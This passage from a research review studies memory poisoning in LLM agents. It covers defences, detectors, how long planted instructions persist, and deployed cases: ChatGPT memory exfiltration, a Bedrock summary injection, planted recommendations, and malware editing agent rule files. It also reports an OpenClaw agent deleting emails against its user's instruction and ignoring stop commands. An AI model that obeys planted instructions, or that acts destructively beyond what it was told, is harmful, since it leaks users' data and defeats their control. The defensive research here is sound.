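Pulipaka and colleagues tried to prevent planted memories by changing the prompt. The simplest change was a short warning at the end of the system prompt not to update memory based on outside content alone. They also improved the warning with an automatic method called GEPA, which runs a model on hostile documents and genuine requests to save something, has another model diagnose the errors, and revises the wording. Another defence placed markers around the document and a reminder after it that its contents were untrusted.

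They tested each defence twice, first with the original attack and then with an adaptive one, in which the attacker had tuned the planted text with the defence in place. The table shows how often behaviour memories reached the store through the memory tool under the original attack and then under the adaptive one:

| Model | Short warning | Optimised warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
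|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% to 93% | 0% to 3% | 70% to 84% | 16% to 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% to 90% | 1% to 15% | 5% to 5% | 2% to 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% to 7% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87% to 99% | 6% to 65% | 5% to 3% | 3% to 3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% to 97% | 0% to 25% | 79% to 67% | 68% to 56% |

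The same short warning stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on the GPT models. The optimised warning seemed broadly effective against the original attacks, but after the attacker adapted to it, Kimi stored almost two-thirds of the planted memories. For action memories, Kimi's rate under this defence rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. A developer who tested only known attacks would have missed this. The adapted text did worse than the original for markers on DeepSeek, so these rates are not upper limits on what an attacker could achieve.

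Some of the low figures in the table also depend on the planted text being at the end of the document. In a separate test with markers on, the researchers moved the adaptive text into the body. Kimi then stored 53% to 61% of the behaviour memories, up from 3%, while the rate for GPT-5.5 rose from 4% to at most 8%. The apparent success of markers on Kimi is therefore partly a result of where the test placed the text.

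The warnings did little harm to normal use. With the short or optimised warning, the models called the memory tool for all but one of 840 direct requests to remember something, and the saved content matched the request in 95% of cases.

Another approach is to scan a document before the assistant reads it. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, detected at least 99.9% of planted instructions and never flagged a clean document. Much smaller versions of Gemma missed between an eighth and a third of the planted instructions. The test used 20 fixed types of planted text, all recognisable as instructions and none adapted to the scanner.

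Detectors catch far fewer attacks when nothing in the text looks like an instruction. Dash and colleagues tested four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signals, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts, records or procedures. PromptArmor also flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Retraining another detector, PIGuard, on memory attacks raised its detection rate for attacks of the second kind from 18% to 47%, but also produced more false alarms. In Xie and colleagues' tests, four detectors caught at most 14.8% of attacks in the session where the content arrived, and at most 36.2% when it came back in a later session.

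These results fit the limit that Fei and colleagues proved for summaries, which applies to any filter that sees only text. As a remedy, Dash and colleagues propose controlling what the agent may write to memory and recording where each entry came from, which requires changes to the memory store as well as to the prompt.

Pulipaka and colleagues also used activation probes to look for signs of an attack inside the model. These are simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. The researchers trained probes on six open models, using 125 documents with and without planted text, and scored each probe by AUROC. This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen document with planted text than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93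 and 0.99, and moving the planted text to a different place in the document changed the score by less than 0.005.

The internal pattern is partly the same in different models. A probe trained on one model was almost useless on another when the researchers only reduced both models' activations to their main directions of variation. After they rotated one model's internal space to line up with the other's, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for similar probes trained directly on the second model.

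A high AUROC does not by itself make a probe practical. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a probe catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million documents, it would catch 95 of the 100 hostile ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. The clean documents in the study also had no added text, so the probes may partly detect any instruction about memory, whether hostile or not. The researchers did not test the probes against attacks designed to evade them. A company that uses a model only through its provider's API also cannot read the activations that the probes need.

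## How long a stored instruction keeps acting over many sessions

A stored instruction can affect the agent's behaviour again in each new session. Each session also adds entries to the memory, and these entries may compete with the instruction, overwrite it or repeat it. To find the net effect, researchers have followed one planted instruction through a long run of tasks, or stored a rule and tested it again after several unrelated sessions.

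### One instruction in a long run of tasks

*MemoryDojo* reports the most detailed long runs. An agent worked through series of tasks in office software, travel booking, banking or the messaging service Slack, with a separate session for each task. Before each session, the memory system retrieved entries related to the request, and afterwards it processed a record of the session. The researchers intervened only once, by adding an instruction to one tool result in the first session. The instruction called for one small act, such as paying $10 into a particular account or recommending a particular hotel. It never appeared in another tool result, so it could influence later sessions only through memory.

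The main experiment used 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions, each in a single field, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model. It compared five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM writes a note on each session, links it to related notes and may revise older ones. It returns up to five notes, counting linked ones.
- Graphiti stores each session as an episode and extracts facts about how people and things are related. It returns up to ten of these facts, without the episodes.
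- Letta keeps a small core memory in the context at all times, and searches past conversations and an archive for anything else.
- Mem0 extracts single facts from each session and returns up to 20 of them.
- Memora also extracts facts, but links them to the sessions they came from and can return a whole session along with a fact.

After the first session, a language model judged whether the memory contained the instruction in full, reworded or in part. It then judged in the same way what the system retrieved in every later session. These are the results for text that the researchers had not tuned to any memory system:

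| Memory system | Runs that stored it | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent obeyed | Obeyed, if retrieved | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 23.2% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 38.7% |

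Four of the systems stored the instruction in almost every run. Mem0 stored it less often, probably because the model that extracts facts sometimes left it out.

The systems differed much more in how often they retrieved the stored instruction. A-MEM's notes keep much of the original session text, and Memora can return the session behind a fact, so the instruction often came back even when the search had matched something else. In one Memora run, a harmless fact brought back the session that contained the instruction. Graphiti tends to leave the instruction out of what it returns. In one banking run, the stored episode contained the exact instruction, but the facts that Graphiti returned did not mention it. The agent never saw the instruction in that session, although a search of the whole store would have found it.

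The agent obeyed tuned text more often in every system. It did so in 44% of later tasks with A-MEM, 46% with Letta, 30% with Memora and 21% with Mem0, but still only 9% with Graphiti. In Letta, tuning raised the retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but it raised the share of retrieved instructions that the agent obeyed from 24% to 64%.

Tuned text also made the first session a poor predictor of later ones. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed tuned text in 19% of the sessions where it arrived, less than half the rate in later sessions. The agent was slightly more likely to obey untuned text in the session where it arrived (25%) than in later ones (21%).

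The rates depend on the model as well as the memory. The researchers gave the same tuned text to three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the instruction in every later session, but the agent obeyed it in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Letta retrieved the instruction in 82% of later sessions, and the agent obeyed it in 5%.

### Why a few runs account for most of the effect

The share of later tasks affected says little about how many agents a stored instruction affects. Take Mem0, where the agent obeyed in 7.9% of later tasks. The 93 series contain 709 later sessions, or about 7.6 each. If the agent had a 7.9% chance of obeying in every session, regardless of what it did in the others, the share of runs with at least one affected task would be

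$$1 - (1 - 0.079)^{7.6} \approx 0.47$$

The observed share was 14.5%. The 47% is rough, because 40 of the series have only four later sessions while the longest has 34. Applying the formula to each series separately and averaging the results gives 43%, which is still about three times the observed share. The same calculation for all five systems shows the same pattern:

| Memory system | Runs affected, if sessions were independent | Runs actually affected | Affected tasks per affected run |
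|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 75% | 46% | 3.5 |
| Graphiti | 42% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Letta | 65% | 17% | 7.0 |
| Mem0 | 43% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Memora | 74% | 39% | 4.0 |

Most runs have no affected tasks, and a minority have several. This clustering is most extreme in Letta, with 7.0 affected tasks per affected run when the average run has only 7.6 later sessions. This may be because the model sees the instruction in every session if Letta writes it into core memory, but otherwise sees it only when a search retrieves it.

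Failed storage explains only part of the clustering in Mem0. If the affected tasks all fall in the 61% of runs that stored the instruction, 13% of the tasks in those runs are affected. If each task were affected independently, we would still expect 36% of all runs to be affected. Differences between fields probably explain some of the rest, because some of the planted acts worked much better than others. Obeying once may also contribute, since it leaves a record in memory that can encourage the agent to obey again.

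Because the payments are clustered, an agent that has paid the attacker once is much more likely than average to do so again. Its owner should therefore inspect its memory rather than treat the payment as an isolated error.

The owner also learns more from uneventful sessions than if sessions were independent. In a rough model where 14.5% of Mem0 agents obey in 54.5% of their sessions and the rest never obey, the overall rate is still 7.9%. After an agent goes three sessions without obeying, the chance that it is in the first group falls to about 1.6%, and the chance that it obeys in the next session falls below 1%. If sessions were independent, the chance for the next session would still be 7.9%.

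This reassurance doesn't apply to rules that take effect only when a particular topic comes up, such as the false memory about offer letters in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a separate class of attack because the stored entry looks neutral until the right context appears.

### Persistence and propagation

*MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, the survival of the original entry, from propagation, the spread of the instruction to other entries. To detect propagation, it compares the memory before and after the first session and marks every entry the instruction was written to. If a later session retrieves the instruction from an unmarked entry, the instruction must have spread.

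The first three columns of figures below divide the sessions that retrieved untuned text by where it came from. The last two give the share that involved any copy, with or without the original:

| Memory system | Original only | Copies only | Both | Any copy, untuned text | Any copy, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 40% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 18% | 37% |
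| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 38% | 52% |

The original entry was present in at least 92% of these sessions, so untuned instructions persisted mainly because nothing removed them. But copies were often present too, so deleting only the original at that point would have left the instruction in context in 18% to 40% of the sessions.

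Copies of the instruction were most common in A-MEM and Memora. A-MEM can rewrite an old, harmless note when a related one arrives, so the instruction can spread to notes that didn't previously contain it. In Letta, copies were rarely retrieved without the original, as expected if the original is in core memory.

Stored instructions may propagate more in other agents than they did in this experiment. The record saved to memory after each session leaves out whatever the system had retrieved, so the system could not directly save a retrieved instruction again. A copy had to come from something the agent did or wrote, or from the memory system's own revisions. An agent that saves its full prompt after each session would probably make more copies.

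When the researchers tuned the text, the agent stored more copies of the instruction and obeyed it more often. They suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established requirement. Obedience could also produce the copies, because an agent that obeys more often leaves more records of having done so. Deleting the copies in some runs and comparing the agent's later behaviour would distinguish between the two explanations.

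An instruction can also spread beyond the memory. When Gadgil and colleagues ran the same attack twice with a harmless session in between, Claude Haiku 4.5 added code that prints the user's SSH key in 6 of 10 first attempts and in all 10 second attempts. By the second attempt, the project already contained a file with that code, and the model copied it because it looked like normal practice. Deleting the rule from the instruction file would not have removed that code. In another case, GPT-5.2 did not recognise the rule about the outdated package as hostile and moved it to AGENTS.md, which is always loaded, from a file that the agent has to open.

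The same experiment shows how a fall in attack success can be mistaken for forgetting. Haiku and GPT-5.5 each installed the outdated package in 8 of 10 first attempts but only 1 of 10 second attempts, although the rule was still in the file every time. Haiku did not reinstall the package because it detected that the first attempt had already installed it, and GPT-5.5 behaved the same way.

### Distance from the first session

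*MemoryDojo* studied longer periods with 31 series of 5 to 60 sessions, which mixed all four fields and shared one memory. In A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the agent obeyed the instruction less often from the 31st session after it was stored onwards than in the first ten. Most of these systems also retrieved the instruction less often. As the store grew, more entries competed with it for a limited number of places in the search results.

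In Letta, the agent obeyed the stored instruction in about 15% of tasks at every distance, and retrieval stayed above 50%. *MemGPT* (2023) describes the design behind Letta, in which the model decides what to move between its context and outside storage. Text in Letta's core memory isn't ranked against other text in a search, so later sessions don't displace it unless the system rewrites that memory.

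Only six of the 31 series have a 31st later session. The last stretch therefore covers a different set of series from the first, and some of the decline could come from that difference. Ruling this out would require following the same long series throughout.

Relevance again made a large difference. In the instruction's own field, the agent obeyed in 11% to 38% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. In the other fields, it obeyed in 0% to 6%. Most of this gap arose after retrieval. A-MEM brought the instruction back in 82% of sessions in its own field and 66% of the others, but once it was back, the agent obeyed in 27% and 5% of them respectively. (The 38% was for Letta. Untuned text had reached only 15% with Letta in the main experiment, which suggests that the mixed series used tuned text.)

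*When Malicious Instructions Persist* tested Claude Code and OpenClaw with four planted rules each, such as one to invite an outside account to every new calendar event. It retested each rule after up to five harmless tasks. The two steepest declines in success rate were from 87% to 50% for a rule about forms in Claude Code, and from 37% to 10% for a rule about emails in OpenClaw. The calendar rule's success rate stayed between 83% and 97% in both agents.

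In all eight combinations, the rate was lower after five tasks than at the start. The average fell from 80% to 73% after one task, 70% after three and 67% after five. If there were no underlying decline and the changes were random, all eight would end lower only about once in 256 times. A modest decline therefore seems likely, though it varies widely with the rule and the agent. The paper is right that the decline was not steady, since several rates rose between two tests.

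### A memory that is already full

The main experiment in *MemoryDojo* started with an empty memory, which is unrealistic for an assistant that someone has used for months. In one variation, the researchers planted tuned text halfway through the single-field series instead of in the first session. In another, they filled the memory before the mixed series with an average of 48 ordinary conversations, about 500 messages in all. The table shows the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed:

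| Memory system | Planted in first session | Planted halfway | Mixed series, empty memory | Mixed series, after 48 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 31.9% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 23.4% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

When the text is planted halfway through, fewer sessions follow, and all of them are closer to the planting. If distance were the only influence, the rates should have risen. They fell in four systems, so the entries already in memory must have made a difference. The rate rose slightly in Mem0. Mem0 adds new facts without having to fit them into existing notes, which may explain why the earlier entries mattered less.

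The 48 conversations already in memory hardly changed how often the systems stored the instruction. They mainly reduced retrieval, which fell from 70% to 38% of later sessions in A-MEM and from 74% to 44% in Memora. Because each run was a long series of tasks, the agent still obeyed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs with Memora, compared with 60% when the memory started empty.

Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no effect. It still stored the instruction in 96% of runs, because every session goes into its searchable history. But retrieval fell from 56% to 8%, which suggests that the instruction rarely reached core memory. The researchers think that existing entries influence what Letta moves into core memory and how it summarises new material. If so, a Letta user would be at much greater risk in the first few sessions than later, and an instruction planted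 while the memory was empty could stay in core memory.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect for attackers who plant entries by querying the agent as users. Even six legitimate entries in memory made the attack much harder. With GPT-4o-mini, however, the attack's success rate rose from 6% when the agent retrieved three entries to 38% when it retrieved ten. Retrieving more entries can therefore offset the protection of a fuller memory.

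A full memory protects much less against a rule tied to a rare topic. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted rules in an email assistant to make it send the user's message to the attacker only when the user mentioned tax, health, legal matters, finances or identity documents. After 100 harmless sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent the message in 80% to 100% of tests, depending on how the assistant stored its memories. The rates for GPT-5-mini ranged from 15% to 85%.

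Das and colleagues also tested Gemini with shorter waits and found no systematic decline up to 100 sessions. In some designs, the order of the harmless sessions mattered more than their number. When the researchers shuffled the same sessions 20 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for a memory that searches fragments of past conversations.

The two experiments differed in how closely other stored entries matched the request, which helps explain the apparent conflict with the decline in *MemoryDojo*. A message about tax closely matches a stored rule about tax, and adding more chats on other subjects doesn't make any of them a closer match. In *MemoryDojo*, the later sessions were tasks similar to those in which the instruction had to act, so their records competed more strongly with it. Das and colleagues had also tuned the text to each topic and type of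 memory. The number of stored entries that match the same request is probably a better guide to how long a rule lasts than the number of sessions.

### Rules that change a detail of the task

The instructions in *MemoryDojo* add an act the user's task does not need, such as a $10 payment, while those in *MemHarmBench* change a detail the task does need. In one example, an expense record lists Northstar Travel as the recipient of a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries. When the user later asks for a summary, the agent produces a complete one that lists Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

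The benchmark has 288 cases, made by placing 24 templates in 12 settings such as email, finance and software maintenance. In 192 cases the rule comes from outside content, and in the other 96 a collaborator with few privileges states it directly. The researchers ran every case three times on OpenClaw and Claude Code with two models from 2025. These are the results for outside content:

| Agent and model | Stored the rule | Obeyed, if stored | Both |
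|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

In 55.7% of the cases with a stored rule, averaged over the four combinations, the agent obeyed the rule, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour such as going in circles. A user who checked only that the summary was finished would find nothing wrong. To spot the change, they would have to compare the recipient with the original record.

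The storage rates are high partly because the test encourages storage. The user's first request tells the agent to adopt a workflow convention from the imported material, and if the agent doesn't store the rule, the researchers follow up once in the same session. In effect, the user has authorised storing some rule, though not this one. For rules about which option to rank first, Claude Code with GPT-5 stored 92% (33 of 36) in the main test and 50% (60 of 120) in a separate set of cases without the follow-up. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the follow-up may not explain the whole gap.

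An agent that had stored one of these rules was also far more likely to obey it (59% to 76%) than the agent in *MemoryDojo* was to obey untuned text it had retrieved (14% to 24%). The models and measures differ, but the type of rule probably matters most. An expense summary has to name a recipient, and a stored convention supplies one, whereas an unrequested payment is an obvious extra step. This explanation fits Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that planted memories work best when they look like helpful background.

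### What happens after two and four sessions

*MemHarmBench* also measured delay directly, using the ranking rules in Claude Code. The researchers exposed the agent to each of 120 cases once, then had it work through four unrelated business sessions. They saved a copy of the memory at the start, after two sessions and after four, and tested each copy with the same request:

| Model | Measure | At once | After 2 sessions | After 4 sessions |
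|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Rule in memory | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | Agent obeyed | 42 | 39 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rule in memory | 48 | 44 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent obeyed | 30 | 27 | 24 |

Nobody asked the agent to delete or correct anything, so the eight rules that disappeared with each model must have been lost in routine updates to its notes. If rules kept disappearing at this rate, half would be gone after about 19 sessions with GPT-5 and 15 with Gemini. But four sessions are too few to show that the rate is constant. Rules that survive the first few updates may be worded or placed in a way that protects them from later ones.

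Individual cases changed in both directions, which the totals do not show. With each model, nine cases in which the agent had obeyed the rule at once no longer showed an effect after four sessions, while three others showed an effect only after the delay. Those three were among 18 cases per model in which the rule was in memory from the start but the agent at first ignored it, so an immediate test would have counted their rules as harmless.

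The late effects may be due to chance rather than to the rules growing stronger. The researchers tested each copy of the memory once, and a model that obeys a rule about 60% to 70% of the time will sometimes ignore it on one attempt and follow it on the next. Repeating the test several times on each copy would show how many of the changes came from chance.

Agents also sometimes do what an attacker wants without any attack. In a related test, Claude Haiku 5.5 ranked the attacker's preferred option first in 6 of 240 cases (2.5%) after seeing only a clean web page, and in 40% of cases when an image on the page contained the planted rule. Low rates after a long delay should therefore be compared with the rate for an agent that never saw the rule.

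### Labels that limit where a rule applies

Knowing a rule's scope could help an agent discard rules that do not apply to its task. *MemHarmBench* tested this with a rule that changes a protected software setting, varying only the field that names the record the rule applies to. In half of the cases, this was the record the agent was working on, and in the other half it was a different one.

| Model | Stored, matching label | Stored, conflicting label | Obeyed if stored, matching label | Obeyed if stored, conflicting label |
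|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 40% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 30% | 70% | 67% |

A conflicting label reduced storage of the rule by 20 points with both models. It made less difference once the agent had stored the rule. In some GPT-5 runs, the agent explained the conflict away and saved the rule as if it applied. A label in the attacker's own file is also weak protection, because the attacker can write a matching one.

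### Loss without fading

Within a single long context, models start to follow some rules less often even though the text is still there. By contrast, in the delay test in *MemHarmBench*, almost all of the decline in obedience to stored rules can be explained by rules disappearing from memory. GPT-5 obeyed 42 times when 60 rules were in memory and 36 times when 52 were left, about 70% in both cases. Gemini's rates were 63% and 60%.

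*MemoryDojo* reports a similar result for memories that were already full. The 48 conversations cut retrieval of the instruction roughly in half in A-MEM and by two-fifths in Memora. When the instruction was retrieved, the agent still obeyed it about 12% of the time in both systems. This rate fell slightly in Mem0 and rose in Graphiti. Only Letta had a large drop, from 26% to zero, perhaps because text found by a search influences Letta's agent less than text in core memory does.

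A stored rule seems to stop acting mainly because the system loses it or stops retrieving it. Disuse alone does not appear to weaken it, and a rule that has been crowded out may take effect again when a request closely matches it. Neither study found a number of sessions after which every stored rule had stopped working, in tests that ran for up to 59 later sessions in *MemoryDojo* and 100 in *Trojan Hippo Bench*.

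The calendar time covered by a session count depends on how often someone opens a session. Someone who opens five a day reaches 59 sessions in about 12 days, while someone who opens one a week takes more than a year. Under Copilot Memory's 28-day limit for unused entries, the first user would have 140 sessions in which to make a request that matches a planted rule, and the second would have only four.

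## What has happened in deployed assistants

The rates reported so far come from experiments in which researchers chose the documents, the requests and usually the attacks. There is much less evidence from commercial products and their ordinary users. Researchers have shown that planted instructions can persist in such products, and companies have tried to plant them, but the best-documented damage was accidental.

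### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

In *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a September 2024 post on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a single web page could make ChatGPT's macOS app leak everything its user typed from then on. Text on the page caused the model to store an instruction using its memory tool. ChatGPT included this instruction in every new conversation, where it made the app load an image from the attacker's server. The image's address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, and the image could be invisible.

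Rehberger had reported the image part of the problem in April 2023. OpenAI added a check on image addresses that December, but only in the web version. Each app had to run the check itself, and the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 had the same weakness. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could also plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration that combined the two problems, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

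The fix restricted the image route but did not stop web pages from planting memories. Rehberger also warned that the address check still lets some information leak. An instruction planted before the update would presumably have stayed in memory and kept appearing in every new conversation, where it could do damage again if an attacker found a better way to get data out. Pulipaka and colleagues' checks on the public ChatGPT website showed that the memory tool was still open to planting in 2026.

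Rehberger's post describes no victims, but it shows that an attack that stops working can be made to work again. The text on the test page stopped working at some point in July 2024, and Rehberger then found a version that worked.

### A session summary on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a different route into memory. It targeted Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. If the developer switches on memory, a model summarises each session when it closes or times out, and the harness adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* explains that the summariser's input includes the text of any web page the agent opened. The memory manager in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests did not receive such text.

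The researchers built a travel chatbot with Amazon's default prompts and its Nova Premier model. They asked it to read a web guide to national parks that contained hidden text aimed at the summariser. The chatbot answered the question normally, so a user would have had no reason to be suspicious. When the session ended, the summary included the planted instruction under an invented heading. Several days later, the researchers asked the chatbot to book a new trip. It did so correctly, but also sent the booking details to an outside address.

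Developers can keep these summaries for up to 365 days, but the instruction might last longer. The default prompt tells the summariser to record every action the agent took, with its parameters, and includes earlier summaries. If an agent had sent data to an outside address, its next summary might therefore include that address, and that summary would have its own retention period. Unit 42 did not test whether this happens.

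Amazon told Unit 42 that developers can easily prevent the attack by enabling Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that the researchers had left off. Unit 42 agrees that the demonstration does not reveal a vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and it reports no change to the product. But it gives no results with the filter on, and other filters missed many memory attacks in tests by Dash and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. Unit 42's parent company sells its own filter, so Unit 42 has a commercial interest in publicising the risk. The article describes one successful attack and gives no success rate.

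### Companies that plant recommendations

Outside research, the clearest evidence of planted instructions comes from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting instructions to AI assistants behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also include marketing copy for the assistant to remember.

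Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as the software package CiteMET. Their makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often. The links targeted assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity.

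These prompts have an advantage over text hidden in a document because the link fills in the user's own input box. The model therefore receives the instruction as a message from the user, whose instructions rank above anything in a web page. Defences that mark outside documents as untrusted would not cover these prompts unless the harness also recorded that the text came from a link. Someone who later found the entry in their saved memories might assume they had asked for it, because the instruction was sent as their own message.

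Microsoft demonstrates the technique with a fictional website, which ends up in an assistant's memory as a trusted source, but does not show that the prompts changed anyone's recommendations. It says that success varied between assistants and over time. Its accounts of a company choosing the wrong supplier or a parent getting bad advice about a game are hypothetical. The figure of 50 counts different prompts, so it doesn't measure how many people clicked or how many assistants stored anything. It also leaves out any button whose link never appeared in the email traffic Microsoft reviewed.

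An effect is still plausible, because planted memories of product preferences often influenced conversations in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. But those memories described what the user liked, while most of the prompts Microsoft quotes describe a source as trustworthy, so the result may not apply to those prompts.

Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. Blocking new attempts does not by itself delete memories an assistant has already saved. Microsoft recommends that users review their saved memories and delete any they don't want, which they can do in their settings.

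### Planted text on live web pages

Deleting a planted memory protects an agent only temporarily if the agent keeps returning to the page the memory came from. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources, which find servers by scanning the internet, brought the total to about 15,400.

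How long such text stays online depends partly on who put it there. Of the instructions in the crawl, 81% came from the operators of the websites. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, which are technical information a server sends with a page. Visitors never see these headers, which normally stay until the operator changes the server's settings. Another 18% were in material such as job advertisements, which usually come down after a while, and 2% were in comments and similar user posts, which a moderator can delete.

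If an agent adopts the instruction with probability $q$ on each visit, and the visits are independent, the chance that a cleaned agent picks it up again within $n$ visits is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages with planted instructions, and the models followed them in at most 8% of trials. The highest rate was for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. At 8% per visit, an agent would have a 57% chance of picking up the instruction again within ten visits, and at 1% the chance would be about 10%. These ten-visit figures are only illustrative, because following an instruction during a summary is different from saving it to memory.

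Most of the instructions in the study also have little to do with memory. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and others are requests for a story or attempts to make the AI system stop with an error. None of the ten most common templates includes an explicit instruction to save anything. The one closest to Microsoft's examples describes a page as the only trustworthy source on its subject and includes an instruction to cite it in all discussions. That template appeared 541 times, all on one website.

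The search method partly explains this. The researchers searched for about 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and then checked the matches by hand. This would miss a planted statement about what the user prefers, and probably most of the buttons that Microsoft found, because their prompts only ask the assistant to summarise something and remember something. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common memory poisoning is on the web.

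### Malware and instruction files

Malicious software can alter an agent's instruction files without persuading a model to do it. In May 2026, the security company Socket reported a campaign called TrapDoor that spread malware through npm, PyPI and Crates.io, three public collections of software packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions, with the first activity on 22 May. According to Socket, the packages steal passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers, including AI developers.

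The security company SOCRadar advises anyone who may have installed the packages to look for unexpected changes to CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, an instruction file for the coding tool Cursor. This suggests that tampering with agents' rules was part of the campaign, but it doesn't show that any agent followed an altered rule. Uninstalling a package might not undo its changes to other files. If a developer had already shared an altered file in a project, the rule would also reach agents on computers that never had the malware.

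SOCRadar notes that public reports do not establish a definitive list of victims or the size of any losses. Even if the losses were known, most of them could have come from stolen credentials, which the malware can take without involving an AI agent.

### An inbox deleted after compaction

The most widely reported accident happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In posts on 23 February 2026 that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue described asking an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue said the large inbox had triggered compaction, and the agent had lost the instruction in the process.

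A screenshot shows that Yue sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm telling the agent to stop, but it continued to run commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the host computer to shut down its processes.

Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshot refers to moving emails to the trash. Many mail services let users restore trashed emails for a while, so some of the loss may have been temporary.

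No outside party has confirmed the cause either. TechCrunch said it could not independently verify what happened, in a story reposted by poweredbyai.app as *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, a review of the public record, found no session logs, full prompts or analysis by OpenClaw's developers.

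Yue's explanation fits the known facts well. The same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox without this problem, and in Wang and colleagues' laboratory version of the task, agents likewise deleted emails only after compaction. An instruction in the agent's files telling it to be proactive may also have contributed. Yue had removed all the instructions of this kind she could find before the incident but told a commenter that she might have missed something. The two causes could have combined, because a leftover instruction in a file would survive the compaction that removed a rule from the chat.

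VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, explains why a large inbox is a particular risk. Before a normal compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent an extra turn to save important notes to disk. With a 200,000-token context window and the default settings described in the guide, this happens at

$$200{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 176{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

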